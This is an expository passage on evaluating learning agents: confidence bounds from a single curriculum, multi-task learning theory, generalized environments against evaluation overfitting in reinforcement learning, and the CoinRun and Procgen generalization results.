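For 95% confidence, setting 2exp(−2kt²) equal to 0.05 gives k = ln(40)/(2t²), where k is the number of curricula and t is the margin. For a margin of 0.1, this is 3.689/0.02 = 184.4, so the evaluator needs 185 curricula. A margin of 0.05 requires 738.

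Solving for t instead gives the margin for k curricula, t = √(ln(40)/(2k)). With one curriculum, the margin is about 1.36, which is more than the scale's entire length of 1. Agent B's score of 0.70 therefore gives an interval from −0.66 to 2.06, which rules out no value on the scale.

Hoeffding's inequality is known to be loose. According to *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, an interval that Anderson proposed in 1969 is never worse than Hoeffding's and needs only the same bounded scale. But with one score, a better method can narrow the interval very little. If μ were below 1.75%, B could score 70% or more on at most 2.5% of curricula, because otherwise those scores alone would raise the average above 1.75%. The same argument applied to lost points rules out values of μ above 99.25%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that μ lies between 1.75% and 99.25%. This method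 excludes only 2.5% of the scale, whatever the score.

### How much an assumption buys

Surprisingly, a single observation X from a normal distribution is enough to give a confidence interval for the mean, even when the spread is also unknown. In *An Effective Confidence Interval for the Mean*, Wall, Boen and Tweedie (2001) give the interval X ± 9.68|X|, which contains the mean at least 95% of the time. The paper drew several published comments, including one from Hodge and Huang (2002). Edelman (1990), in *A Confidence Interval for the Center of an Unknown Unimodal Distribution*, gives an earlier interval that needs only a single-peaked distribution, and credits Abbot and Rosenblatt with the first proof that one observation can be enough.

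One observation gives no estimate of the spread, so the interval's width is based on the distance from X to a fixed reference point, which is zero in the formula. An evaluator can choose any other reference point a before the test, and the interval becomes X ± 9.68|X − a|. This misses the mean only if X lands in a narrow window around a, whose width is about a fifth of the distance from a to the mean. X rarely lands there if the spread is small compared with that distance, because the window is too far from the mean, or if the spread is large, because the window is then narrow compared with the spread. The interval misses most often, 5% of the time, when the distance is about one standard deviation.

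With zero as the reference point, Agent B's score of 70% gives an interval of 70 ± 678, which is useless. If the evaluator had predicted 68% beforehand, the interval from the same single curriculum would be 70 ± 19, or 51% to 89%. A bad prediction widens the interval without making it less reliable.

All of this assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and one score isn't enough to check that. Scores of this kind may well not follow one, since some agents in GoodAI's contest spent the whole 24 hours on the first task. An agent might score exactly 0% on 30% of curricula and around 70% on the others. With zero as the reference point, its interval would be 0 ± 0 whenever it scored 0%, so the supposed 95% interval would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

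Knowing the standard deviation also helps a great deal. The table shows what each further assumption is worth, at 95% confidence. (The second row uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any shape of distribution.)

| What the evaluator assumes | Margin from one curriculum | Curricula needed for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Scores lie between 0 and 100 | 136 points | 185 |
| Their standard deviation is also known to be 10 | 45 points | 20 |
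| They also follow a bell curve | 20 points | 4 |

The evaluator can't get the standard deviation from one curriculum, so it would have to come from somewhere else.

### Baxter's model of learning from many tasks

GoodAI's contestants had a harder problem than an evaluator with one finished agent, because they had to use the public curriculum to choose between many possible agents and wanted one that would also do well on other curricula. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) analyses this kind of choice.

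A learning program can only find a rule within the set it searches, which Baxter calls its *hypothesis space*. If the space is too small, it may not contain a good rule, and if it is too large, the program needs too many examples to find one. An expert normally chooses the space, but Baxter asks whether a program could choose it by training on related tasks.

The model works as follows:

1. An *environment* is a probability distribution Q over tasks. In a handwriting environment, for example, one task might be to tell the letter A from all other characters, and another to do the same for B.
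2. The program receives n tasks drawn independently from Q, with m labelled examples of each.
3. For each hypothesis space available to it, the program can find the rule that makes the smallest error on each task's examples, and average those errors over the n tasks.
4. It wants a space that would have a low average error over the whole environment, including tasks it has never met.

Errors lie between 0 and 1. Baxter proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error over the environment exceeds the average in training by no more than ε, for every available space at once, if m is large enough and

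n ≥ max{ (256/ε²) ln(8C/δ), 64/ε² }.

Here C measures how much choice the program has. Roughly, it is the number of representative spaces needed to approximate all the others closely.

This condition always fails with n = 1. A margin ε of 1 or more would be worthless, because no error can exceed 1, and for any smaller ε the second term alone requires more than 64 tasks. Extra examples don't help, because m doesn't appear in the condition. Baxter explains that the program must see enough tasks to be confident about the environment, as well as enough examples to be confident about each task.

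But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and its constants are very large. Even if the program has no choice (C = 1), the condition requires about 130,000 tasks for a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 draws to assess one finished agent to the same margin. Far fewer tasks may be enough in practice. Baxter mentions an experiment in which a program learned from 400 Japanese characters how to compare images, then used that method unchanged to learn 2,600 new characters.

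What a program learns from one task is probably specific to that task. This is a better argument for using more than one task than the theorem, which doesn't prove that one is too few. Suppose a program practises only on the letter A. It might learn to straighten a tilted image before examining it, which would help with every letter. Or it might learn to look for a crossbar between two slanting lines, which wouldn't help with O. A few examples of O would distinguish the two methods, but a million more examples of A might not, because both could work perfectly on A.

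Baxter also has a theorem for programs that only need to do well on the tasks they practised on. It sets no minimum number of tasks, so one is enough. Having only the public curriculum to practise on would therefore not have been a problem for a contestant whose agent would never face another.

More flexible programs need more tasks. Baxter calculates how many for a neural network in which all tasks share one set of features. The number of tasks that guarantees a good result grows in proportion to W, the number of adjustable weights in the shared part. The number of examples needed per task is proportional to k + W/n, where k is the number of features and n is the number of tasks. If k is 10 and W is 10,000, a single task needs about 10,010 examples, ignoring constant factors, but 1,000 tasks need only about 20 each.

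In GoodAI's account, whole curricula are drawn independently, so each curriculum corresponds to one task in Baxter's model. Contestants therefore had n = 1, however many tasks the curriculum contained. The tasks would count separately only if GoodAI had drawn each one independently from a common pool, which it had not.

### When the tasks depend on each other

*Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (Pentina and Lampert, 2015) extends Baxter's model to tasks that aren't independent. In the paper's example, each task is to predict the outcome of a chess game, so games that involve the same player are related.

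The method is to link every pair of dependent tasks and then divide the tasks into groups that contain no linked pairs. Let w be the smallest number of groups needed, though the exact definition allows a task to belong partly to several groups. Uncertainty about the environment shrinks in proportion to √(w/n) with n dependent tasks, compared with √(1/n) if the tasks are independent, so n dependent tasks reduce uncertainty about as much as n/w independent ones.

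Suppose ten designers write ten tasks each, and tasks by the same designer depend on each other. Each group can contain only one task from each designer, so w = 10 and the hundred tasks count as ten independent tasks. If one designer writes all hundred and every task depends on every other, each task needs its own group, so w = 100 and the hundred tasks count as one. GoodAI's public curriculum, which one team designed as a whole, is probably close to this case. If each task depended only on the tasks immediately before and after it, two groups would be enough and the hundred tasks would count as fifty.

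This result allows tasks to depend on each other, but they must still come from one fixed environment, and we must know which tasks depend on which. A curriculum that gets harder doesn't meet the first requirement, because its later tasks come from a different distribution.

Pentina and Lampert have another result for changing environments, such as tasks of increasing difficulty. Here the program looks for a good *transfer algorithm*, a procedure that learns each task from its own data and the previous task's data, rather than for a hypothesis space that suits every task. In their illustration, the tasks involve classifying points in a plane into two classes, and the whole pattern turns by 30 degrees from one task to the next. The transfer algorithm turns the old data by some angle before reusing it, and the program has to find the best angle. Since every step is the same, each new task gives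 more evidence about the angle, and after n tasks the uncertainty has shrunk in proportion to 1/√(n − 1).

One long sequence can be informative, but Pentina and Lampert have to assume that the expected performance of each transfer algorithm stays the same throughout the sequence. They call the assumption natural because without it, an algorithm that worked on every task so far might fail on later ones, but that isn't evidence that the assumption is true. The best agent in GoodAI's contest passed nearly a quarter of the tasks and then got stuck, so its early results would have been a poor predictor of its later ones. Even where the assumption holds, the result applies to the next task in the same sequence, not to a new curriculum from another designer.

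These results also assume that the program learns from examples someone gives it, whereas an agent's own actions affect what it sees. *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) partly addresses this by extending Baxter's model to tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

### Ways to get more from one curriculum

The most effective solution is to know the program that generates the curricula. An evaluator who fully knows D has nothing to estimate and can generate as many curricula as the available compute allows. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (posted online in 2019) similarly concludes that a learner that already knows the true distribution over tasks gains no advantage from learning several of them.

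If only a few numbers in the generator are unknown, one curriculum may be enough to estimate them. Suppose a generator picks each of twenty tasks independently, with the same unknown probability p that each is a memory task. If a curriculum contains five memory tasks, the estimate of p is 25%, with a margin of about 19 points. But this works only for numbers that all curricula share. If the generator picks a new value of p for each curriculum, one curriculum gives the evaluator a sample of only one value.

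Somebody also has to write the generator, and the results apply only to the curricula it can produce. The robot benchmark in *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), for example, has a generator that takes instruction templates, such as "Open ...", from a large dataset of everyday human activities. It then chooses a scene, places the objects and writes the goal as a logical formula. In principle it can produce an unlimited number of tasks, but it doesn't determine which tasks belong in a curriculum or in what order. For benchmarking, Liu and colleagues provide a fixed set of 130 tasks.

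An evaluator can also turn one curriculum into many by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as mirroring the mazes, swapping the symbols (as GoodAI's scrambler probably did), or reordering tasks that don't build on one another. Twenty tasks can be arranged in more than two billion billion orders, but the variants differ only in the ways the evaluator thought of. Suppose scores vary between curricula with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a variance of 100, and task order accounts for 36 of that. Testing an agent on every possible order would remove the 36 and leave 64, so the remaining error would be 8 points.

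The evaluator might instead treat the tasks inside the curriculum as the sample. If the scores on any two of its tasks have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, twenty tasks are worth about four, and even an infinite number would be worth only five. The usual standard error, which treats the twenty tasks as independent, would be too small by a factor of about 2.2. Unfortunately, one curriculum doesn't reveal ρ. If its tasks all happen to suit the agent, the scores look just like those of a better agent on an average curriculum.

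The remaining option is expert judgement. Suppose an expert expects μ to be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and believes that scores vary between curricula with a standard deviation of 10. If both follow bell curves, combining these beliefs with B's score of 70% gives an estimate for μ of 66%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. If the expert instead believes that scores vary by 20 points, the estimate falls to 60%, with a standard deviation of 14. B's score gives little reason to prefer one belief to the other. If several experts are available, it is probably better to have each write a curriculum without seeing the others. This takes much more work, as GoodAI found with its own, but it produces evidence about how much curricula differ.

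### How much scores vary in experiments

Most measurements of this spread come from experiments that change the order of a fixed set of tasks. One of the most thorough is reported in *Learning to Learn* by Singh, You and colleagues (2022). For each of three image collections (handwritten digits, clothes, and photographs of animals and vehicles), they taught a neural network five classes, one at a time, showing it each training image only once. They tried all 120 possible orders of the classes with three learning methods, using three random starting points for each method. One method was plain training, and the other two were designed to preserve what the network had already learned.

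Depending on the order, average accuracy ranged from 19% to 26% with plain training and from 20% to 24% with the other two methods. In another version, with ten classes in five fixed pairs, it ranged from 10% to 24%.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the order strongly affects performance, but the effect is fairly small in percentage points. The highest and lowest of 120 scores from a bell curve are typically about five standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is probably about 1.4 points when the range is 7 points, and about 2.7 when it is 14. The effect may be small partly because the network learned so little. A network that had forgotten everything but the last of five classes would still score about 20% by always naming that class. Nearly all the scores were close to this level, so the order had little room to raise or lower them. Scores might vary more with the order if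 the network learned better.

Singh and colleagues also tested people, using computer-generated objects that nobody had seen before. The objects came in five families with surnames such as Davis and Evans. Participants studied two families first and then one more at a time, with 30 seconds for each, which gives 60 possible orders. After each round, they had to name the family of objects shown for a fifth of a second. Singh and colleagues recruited 242 people online and kept the 169 who passed attention checks, which left two to four people for each order.

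Three people per order is too few to measure the effect of order on people with any precision. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), averages of three people would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The best and worst of 60 orders would then be around 40 points apart even if order had no effect.

The study found some evidence that people and machines benefit from similar orders. The machines' best orders scored 0.13 higher than random orders on its measure of agreement with people's best orders. Singh and colleagues also wrote a program to predict good orders from how similar the classes look. If such a program worked well, an evaluator could find the easy and hard orders without running them all. But for people it beat random orders by a negligible 0.001, though the paper presents this as a success. For machines, the program's top 30 orders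 included on average 3.4 of the ten best, compared with 2.6 for random choice. With ten classes, the program's average fell to 2.7.

Liu and colleagues tried five orders of their robot tasks with two methods. *Experience replay* stores examples from old tasks and mixes them into later training. *PackNet* reserves part of the network for each task and then freezes it. Performance varied with the order for both methods, but the difference was statistically significant only for PackNet. This may be because of how PackNet divides the network. According to their appendix, it keeps a fixed 25% of the parameters after each task, leaving fewer for each new one. If that means 25% of the parameters still free, the first task gets a quarter of the network and the tenth gets about 2%, so which task comes last matters a great deal.

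The 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier found some larger effects, such as gaps of up to 20 points between the class sequences that Lai and colleagues tested. But these studies also kept the tasks fixed.

Liu and colleagues' main results give some idea of how much scores vary when the tasks differ as well. They trained the same network on four sequences of ten tasks each. Three of the sequences require the robot to distinguish positions, objects and goals respectively, and the fourth contains longer tasks. The table shows the paper's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both learning quickly and remembering. The last column is calculated from the other four.

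| | Long tasks | Positions | Objects | Goals | Standard deviation between sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| PackNet | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

Liu and colleagues ran each sequence three times and report standard errors between 0.00 and 0.06 for these scores. Those errors measure variation between runs, which is mostly much smaller than the variation between sequences. The standard deviation between sequences is equivalent to 10 points on a 100-point scale for experience replay, as in the invented example, and about twice that for PackNet. These estimates are rough, because they designed the four sequences to be different rather than drawing them at random, and four is very few for estimating a standard deviation.

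The best method also depends on the sequence. Experience replay wins on the long tasks by 0.07, and PackNet wins on the other three sequences by 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26. An evaluator who had only the long tasks would have picked experience replay, and repeating the runs would probably have made that choice look more certain. PackNet's average lead is 0.105, but if we treat the four sequences as random draws, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.33, so even all four don't settle which method is better on average.

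## Generalized environments: testing reinforcement learners on sampled problems

Several years before GoodAI's contest, reinforcement learning researchers had proposed testing agents on many sampled problems. They started from Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car has to reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak for it to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The car loses a point for every time step it takes.

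*Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), described a hypothetical "learning algorithm" that starts with the best way to drive the car in Mountain Car and never changes it. No algorithm can beat it on that problem, but it can't learn and would fail on almost any other. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) proposed three ways of testing agents that would reveal this flaw.

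### How designers overfit

Whiteson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overfitting. In *data overfitting*, what the agent has learned fits one set of data too closely and fails on new data from the same environment. In *environment overfitting*, the learning method itself fits the test environment too closely and does badly in other environments it was meant for. The designer usually causes environment overfitting through the choice of learning rate, the way the agent represents its situation, and its initial estimates of what is valuable.

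A simulator solves data overfitting because it can supply fresh data for every test, but it makes environment overfitting worse. In supervised learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, the designer has limited data and can't be sure what process produced it, so the method has to work for a range of possible processes. A designer with a simulator can try thousands of designs and learn a little more about the test environment from each, so by the time of the test the agent may have almost nothing left to discover.

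Environment overfitting also does more damage in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, as Whiteson and colleagues argued in 2009. Refitting a supervised method to a new problem may take only computing time, but an agent that has to earn reward while it learns also loses reward during the refitting.

Most designers don't do this deliberately. Results from a single environment can still be meaningful if researchers ignore what they know about it, but nobody can be sure they have. Whiteson and colleagues therefore assume a designer who only wants the highest score. If a test works even for that designer, honest researchers don't have to worry about their own biases.

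*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives a more recent example of how much these choices matter. One team reported that its method, SimPLe, had beaten an older method, Rainbow, on a set of Atari games. Another team then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger.

### Drawing the environment at random

A *generalized environment* is a pair G = (Θ, P), where Θ is a set of environments and P is a probability distribution over them. The evaluator draws a new environment from P for each trial, and the agent's score summarises its results over all the trials. In the terms used so far, each environment is an instance and G is a task.

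In one example, the agent must keep a simulated helicopter as close as possible to a fixed point. The wind differs from trial to trial, and the agent must work out from the helicopter's movements how to compensate. The designer cannot find out which wind the agent will face, however long they spend tuning it.

If Θ contained only one environment, the designer could calculate the best policy (the rule for choosing actions) in advance, and the agent would have nothing to learn. This would be true even if the environment included randomness, because experience can't reduce randomness once the probabilities are known.

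The idea came from the Reinforcement Learning Competitions, which had taken place every year since 2006. According to *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010), the organisers redesigned that year's evaluation to encourage robust learning methods. In helicopter hovering, one of the six events, they released ten sampled wind settings for training, kept the distribution secret, and tested each agent on fifteen new settings for 1,000 episodes each.

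The winning team had prepared ten policies, one for each training wind. In each test run, its agent tried every policy for one episode and used the best one for the remaining 990. The other entries lost at least a hundred times as much reward. The win was legitimate, but the agent only had to learn which of the ten policies to use during the test. The wind varied only in its speeds along two axes, so ten samples covered the possibilities fairly well.

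Whiteson and colleagues expected that, except in degenerate cases, no fixed policy would do well across a generalized environment. Later results suggest that this depends on how much the environments differ. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues varied the physics of six simulated problems, such as the mass of the car in Mountain Car. PPO, a common algorithm, succeeded in 78% of episodes when trained and tested on one fixed version of each problem, and in 71% when trained and tested on randomly varied versions, even though its policy didn't change during the test. Two algorithms designed to adapt to each new environment succeeded in only 46% and 30%, partly because they were hard to train.

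A high score on a generalized environment shows that the agent copes with the variation in it, but not necessarily that it learns during the test. To show learning, the evaluator should also measure how well the best fixed policy does. PPO's robustness had limits too, since its success rate fell to 48% in tests with physics that its training had not covered.

### The open, secret and meta-generalized methods

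In the *open* method, G is public. The designer can draw any number of environments from it for tuning, and the evaluator then tests the finished agent on new draws. This protects against both data and environment overfitting. Anyone can repeat the test years later, so researchers can use it to measure progress.

The open method does not protect against errors in G. Someone who knows little about typical winds might write a distribution without strong gusts, and designers could then build agents that do well in G but crash in a real storm. Whiteson and colleagues call this *uncertainty overfitting*.

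*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide, recommends using different distributions for training, validation and testing. For an agent that controls a computer network, this means holding out not only random seeds but also whole scenarios, such as link failures and days of heavy traffic. This measures how well the agent copes with a change of distribution, not how well it performs across G.

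In the *secret* method, the evaluator hides G and gives the designer a fixed set of environments for tuning, then tests the agent on a separate sample. Since the designer can't be sure what G is, the agent has to cope with any distribution that could plausibly have produced the tuning set. This also gives some protection against uncertainty overfitting. Nobody has to write G down, as long as someone can supply suitable environments.

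However, a neutral third party that everyone trusts has to run the tests and guard the hidden information. This is feasible in a competition, where all the agents take the test at about the same time. It probably isn't feasible when comparing agents over many years, because the information would have to stay secret the whole time. GoodAI's contest also relied on secrecy, as did later ones such as the Animal-AI Olympics.

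A fixed tuning set can also mislead an honest designer. In the 2009 helicopter event, which had more complicated winds, one team gave its agent a fallback policy for emergencies. The policy had seemed safe in the ten training environments, but these turned out to be misleadingly easy. In one of the twenty test runs, the agent detected danger and switched to the fallback, but the helicopter still crashed.

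The *meta-generalized* method protects against uncertainty overfitting without secrecy. It uses a distribution over distributions, H = (Γ, τ), where Γ is a set of generalized environments and τ gives their probabilities. In each of a series of *meta-trials*, the evaluator draws one generalized environment Gᵢ from H and tests the agent on a series of environments drawn from Gᵢ. Differences between the members of Γ represent the evaluator's uncertainty about the right distribution.

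Merging the two levels into a single distribution over environments would change the problem. Suppose that the wind always blows from the left at half of all airfields and from the right at the other half. An agent flies ten trials at one airfield and has to guess the wind's direction before each. If it guesses at random the first time and then remembers the answer, it averages 9.5 correct guesses. In the merged version, the evaluator picks a new airfield for every trial, so no agent can average more than five. The environments within a meta-trial depend on each other because they share Gᵢ, and an agent can learn about Gᵢ only if the evaluator preserves that dependence.

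The main drawback is the number of trials, which Whiteson and colleagues admit could be prohibitive. Someone also has to specify H, which may be wrong, and designers can fit their agents to it, just as they can fit them to G in the open method. Using H helps if the evaluator can describe a range of plausible distributions but can't choose between them, though it doesn't help with possibilities that nobody thought of.

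### An experiment with 3,024 configurations

To show what a generalized environment can reveal, Whiteson and colleagues tested an adaptive form of *tile coding*. Tile coding divides the range of each measurement, such as the car's position, into cells and learns a value for each cell. Normally the designer has to specify the range. If it is much too wide, the agent wastes most of its cells on values that never occur. In the adaptive version, the agent spreads its cells over the range of values it has seen so far. When it meets a value outside that range, it stretches the cells to cover a larger range and carries over what it has learned.

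The experiment used variations of three standard problems: Mountain Car, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) and Puddle World (crossing an area while avoiding puddles). Each environment added a random amount of noise to the effects of actions and had either fixed or random starting positions. It also scaled, shifted, inverted or bent the measurements, so the same car position could give very different readings in different environments.

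There were three families of agents:

- The adaptive agents knew nothing about the ranges.
- The baseline agents used one fixed range for each measurement, wide enough for every environment in the experiment.
- The "cheater" agents received the exact ranges for each environment.

Each family had 3,024 configurations, which combined seven learning rates with various settings for the tiles and for how far back the agent assigned credit for a reward. Each configuration ran for 70,000 steps in each of 25 tuning environments. That makes 75,600 trials, or about 5.3 billion steps, for each family on each problem. The configuration with the highest average reward then ran for one trial in each of 100 new environments.

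The new environments are needed because the best of 3,024 scores is partly luck. Suppose all the configurations were equally good and scores varied between environments with a standard deviation of 10 points. An average over 25 environments would have a standard error of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 3,024 averages would typically be about 7 points too high.

The adaptive agent did significantly better than the baseline on all three problems and roughly matched the cheater. This doesn't establish that the two were equally good. A comparison that only counts wins over 100 environments needs at least 59 wins to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If the cheater had a 55% chance of winning in each environment, it would reach 59 wins only about a quarter of the time.

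A test on one environment would have hidden the advantage of adapting. The baseline's range has to cover every environment in the experiment, so with only one environment the range would be exactly right, and the baseline would be the same agent as the cheater.

Whiteson and colleagues concede that the experiment is artificial, since they designed the distribution to favour the adaptive agent. They also expected the baseline to do poorly. The results therefore show only that a generalized environment can detect this kind of adaptability when it matters. They don't show that adaptive tile coding is useful in practice, and the paper doesn't recommend it.

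The concession also points to a weakness of the approach, because whoever chooses the distribution can influence which algorithm ranks highest. Researchers have the same power when they choose a single benchmark, but a published distribution at least lets critics see the choice and try another. Castro shows that the ranking of two well-known algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, can change dramatically with the choice of Atari games.

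*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proposes setting the weights through a two-player game, in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks an environment. The aim is to find weights that no algorithm can exploit to improve its ranking. This seems reasonable for a collection of games with no natural weights. But if the distribution is supposed to represent real winds, common winds should count for more, whichever algorithm this favours.

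### Why averages can mislead

The average score depends on the units. Whiteson and colleagues give the example of two pairs of temperatures, −32°C with 130°F and −10°C with 100°F. If we simply average the numbers, the pair with −32 comes out ahead, by 49 to 45. If we first convert everything to Celsius, it falls behind, by about 11 to 14. (The paper gives the Celsius averages as 4 and 7, but this slip doesn't affect the argument.)

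Rewards have the same problem because their scale is often arbitrary. Mountain Car deducts one point per step, but it could deduct 1,000 without changing the best way to drive. But Mountain Car would then outweigh almost everything else in an average over several problems.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a benchmark of Atari games, found a similar effect even after rescaling the scores. When the scores were averaged in one way, one method looked dramatically better than its rivals, entirely because of the game Zaxxon. Packer and colleagues avoided the problem by counting successes, such as reaching the hilltop within 110 steps.

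Whiteson and colleagues suggest a pairwise measure instead, the probability that agent x outscores agent y in the same randomly drawn environment:

P(Sₓ > Sᵧ).

The evaluator runs both agents in each environment and counts the wins. A *sign test* then gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if each agent were equally likely to win. Rescaling an environment's rewards doesn't affect the test because it doesn't change which agent scores higher. To choose between thousands of configurations, the experimenters used Copeland's method, a voting rule that here treats each trial as a voter and picks the configuration that does best in head-to-head comparisons.

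On the separate problems, counting wins led to the same conclusions as averaging. When the experimenters mixed all three problems, the adaptive configuration with the highest average did significantly worse in head-to-head comparisons than the one Copeland's method chose. This shows that the two measures can disagree. The paper also takes it as evidence that averages can mislead, but the comparison favoured Copeland's method, which selects for winning head-to-head. The argument about units is the better reason to distrust the average.

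Counting wins ignores their size, which matters when failures do great damage. In the 2009 helicopter event, the team whose agent crashed in one of the 20 test runs had performed best in the other 19. It would have won easily on a count of wins, but the event added up the rewards, so it finished second. Adding up the rewards is surely better for a helicopter. Whiteson and colleagues likewise prefer averages when the environments are similar and represent real uncertainty, such as different winds, and a count of wins when they are of different kinds.

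Wins also don't always produce a ranking, because agent A may usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A. And a win shows only which agent did better, when both may have done badly. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026) addresses this second problem by generating families of environments whose best policies are known in advance, so an evaluator can measure how far each agent falls short of the best policy.

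### Is specialisation a fault?

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning has suffered from too much generality, and that specialised methods would be more useful. An agent for a particular factory doesn't need to play Atari games. Theorems also show that, under certain conditions, a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others.

Whiteson and colleagues reply by distinguishing *fitting*, which they consider always desirable, from *overfitting*, which they consider never desirable. Fitting customises a method to the target distribution at the expense of environments outside it, while overfitting customises it to the test at the expense of the target distribution. If the target is one factory under varying conditions, for example, specialising in that factory is fitting.

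This reply is true by definition, but it moves the disagreement to the choice of target. Whether the Mountain Car "learner" is overfitted depends on what the experiment is for, which Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, argue researchers often leave unclear. Some want to solve a particular simulator, such as finding the best controller for a simulated wastewater plant. Others use the simulator as a stand-in for the real world, where the agent has to learn while its actions have consequences. Starting with the best policy is ideal if the aim is to solve Mountain Car, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to study learning.

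Vandergrift and colleagues also describe a kind of overfitting that random environments don't prevent. The PQN algorithm learns quickly by practising in up to 1,024 copies of a simulator at once, but an agent in a real data centre has only that one to learn from. Drawing a new simulator for each trial wouldn't reveal the problem if the agent could still make 1,024 copies of it, so the evaluator also has to restrict the agent to what it could do in the target conditions.

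### Sampling whole curricula

A meta-trial is a simple curriculum. In GoodAI's terms, it has a single task, Gᵢ, and the agent faces one instance of it after another. For a longer curriculum, the evaluator samples an ordered sequence of tasks (T₁, …, Tₙ). The evaluator therefore samples the order as well as the tasks, whereas the environments in a meta-trial come in no particular order.

The agent should keep what it learns from one task to the next within a curriculum, but the evaluator has to restore it to its original state before each new curriculum. Otherwise its scores on different curricula would not be independent, because what it learned on earlier ones could affect its later scores.

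Tuning also takes more computation, since the designer has to try each configuration on whole curricula. With twenty tasks per curriculum and 70,000 steps per task, testing 3,024 configurations on 25 curricula would take about 106 billion steps, twenty times as many as in the 2011 experiment.

When two agents are compared, each curriculum counts as one trial, so an agent that beats its rival on all twenty tasks of one curriculum has won once. A one-sided sign test needs at least five curricula to reach significance at the 5% level. With five, the agent must win on all of them, which would happen by chance 1 time in 32. With only one evaluation curriculum, as in GoodAI's contest, an agent no better than its rival would win half the time.

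## CoinRun and Procgen: how many training levels an agent needs

The open method of evaluation, in which anyone can draw new environments from a published distribution, is easiest with video games because a program can build the levels. In *procedural generation*, the program builds each level from a number called a seed. The seed determines everything about the level, such as where the walls and enemies go, so the same seed always gives the same level. There are billions of seeds. A researcher can train an agent on the levels from 200 seeds, test it on levels from other seeds, and know that both sets come from the same distribution.

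In the terms used so far, each game is a task and each level is an instance of that task. With an unlimited supply of levels, researchers could measure how many levels an agent needs to train on before it generalises to the rest of the distribution.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced a simple game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of the level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward.

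Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an unlimited supply, where it encountered about two million. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, then tested it over 10,000 episodes on new levels. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets, so the averages don't depend on a single set.

The table gives the percentage of levels solved, for a three-layer neural network and a deeper one.

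| Training levels | Three-layer: training | New levels | Gap | Deeper: training | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
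| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The deeper network needed 4,000 training levels to bring the gap below two points, and the three-layer network needed 16,000, so the number of levels an agent needs depends on the agent as well as the game. When trained on only 100 levels, the two networks did equally badly on new ones, so an evaluator would have had no reason to prefer either.

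Training an agent that generalised took thousands of levels, but an evaluator needs at most 185 to test a finished agent to within 10 points, by the bound given earlier.

The number of levels needed also varies between games. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 levels and fell below one point only with 64,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins, the gap had nearly closed at 6,400 levels, with average scores of 11.7 in training and 11.4 on new levels. But an agent trained on unlimited levels scored 15.9 on new ones, so more levels may still help even when the gap has nearly closed.

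Training scores in CoinRun-Platforms also rose as the training set grew beyond 1,600 levels, although a larger set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues think that the mix of easier and harder levels acts as a curriculum, and that skills learned on some training levels help on others. Part of the difference could also be in how fast the agents learned, because training ended before any of them had finished learning.

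### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to sixteen games, together called Procgen. The training sets ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to the small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap.

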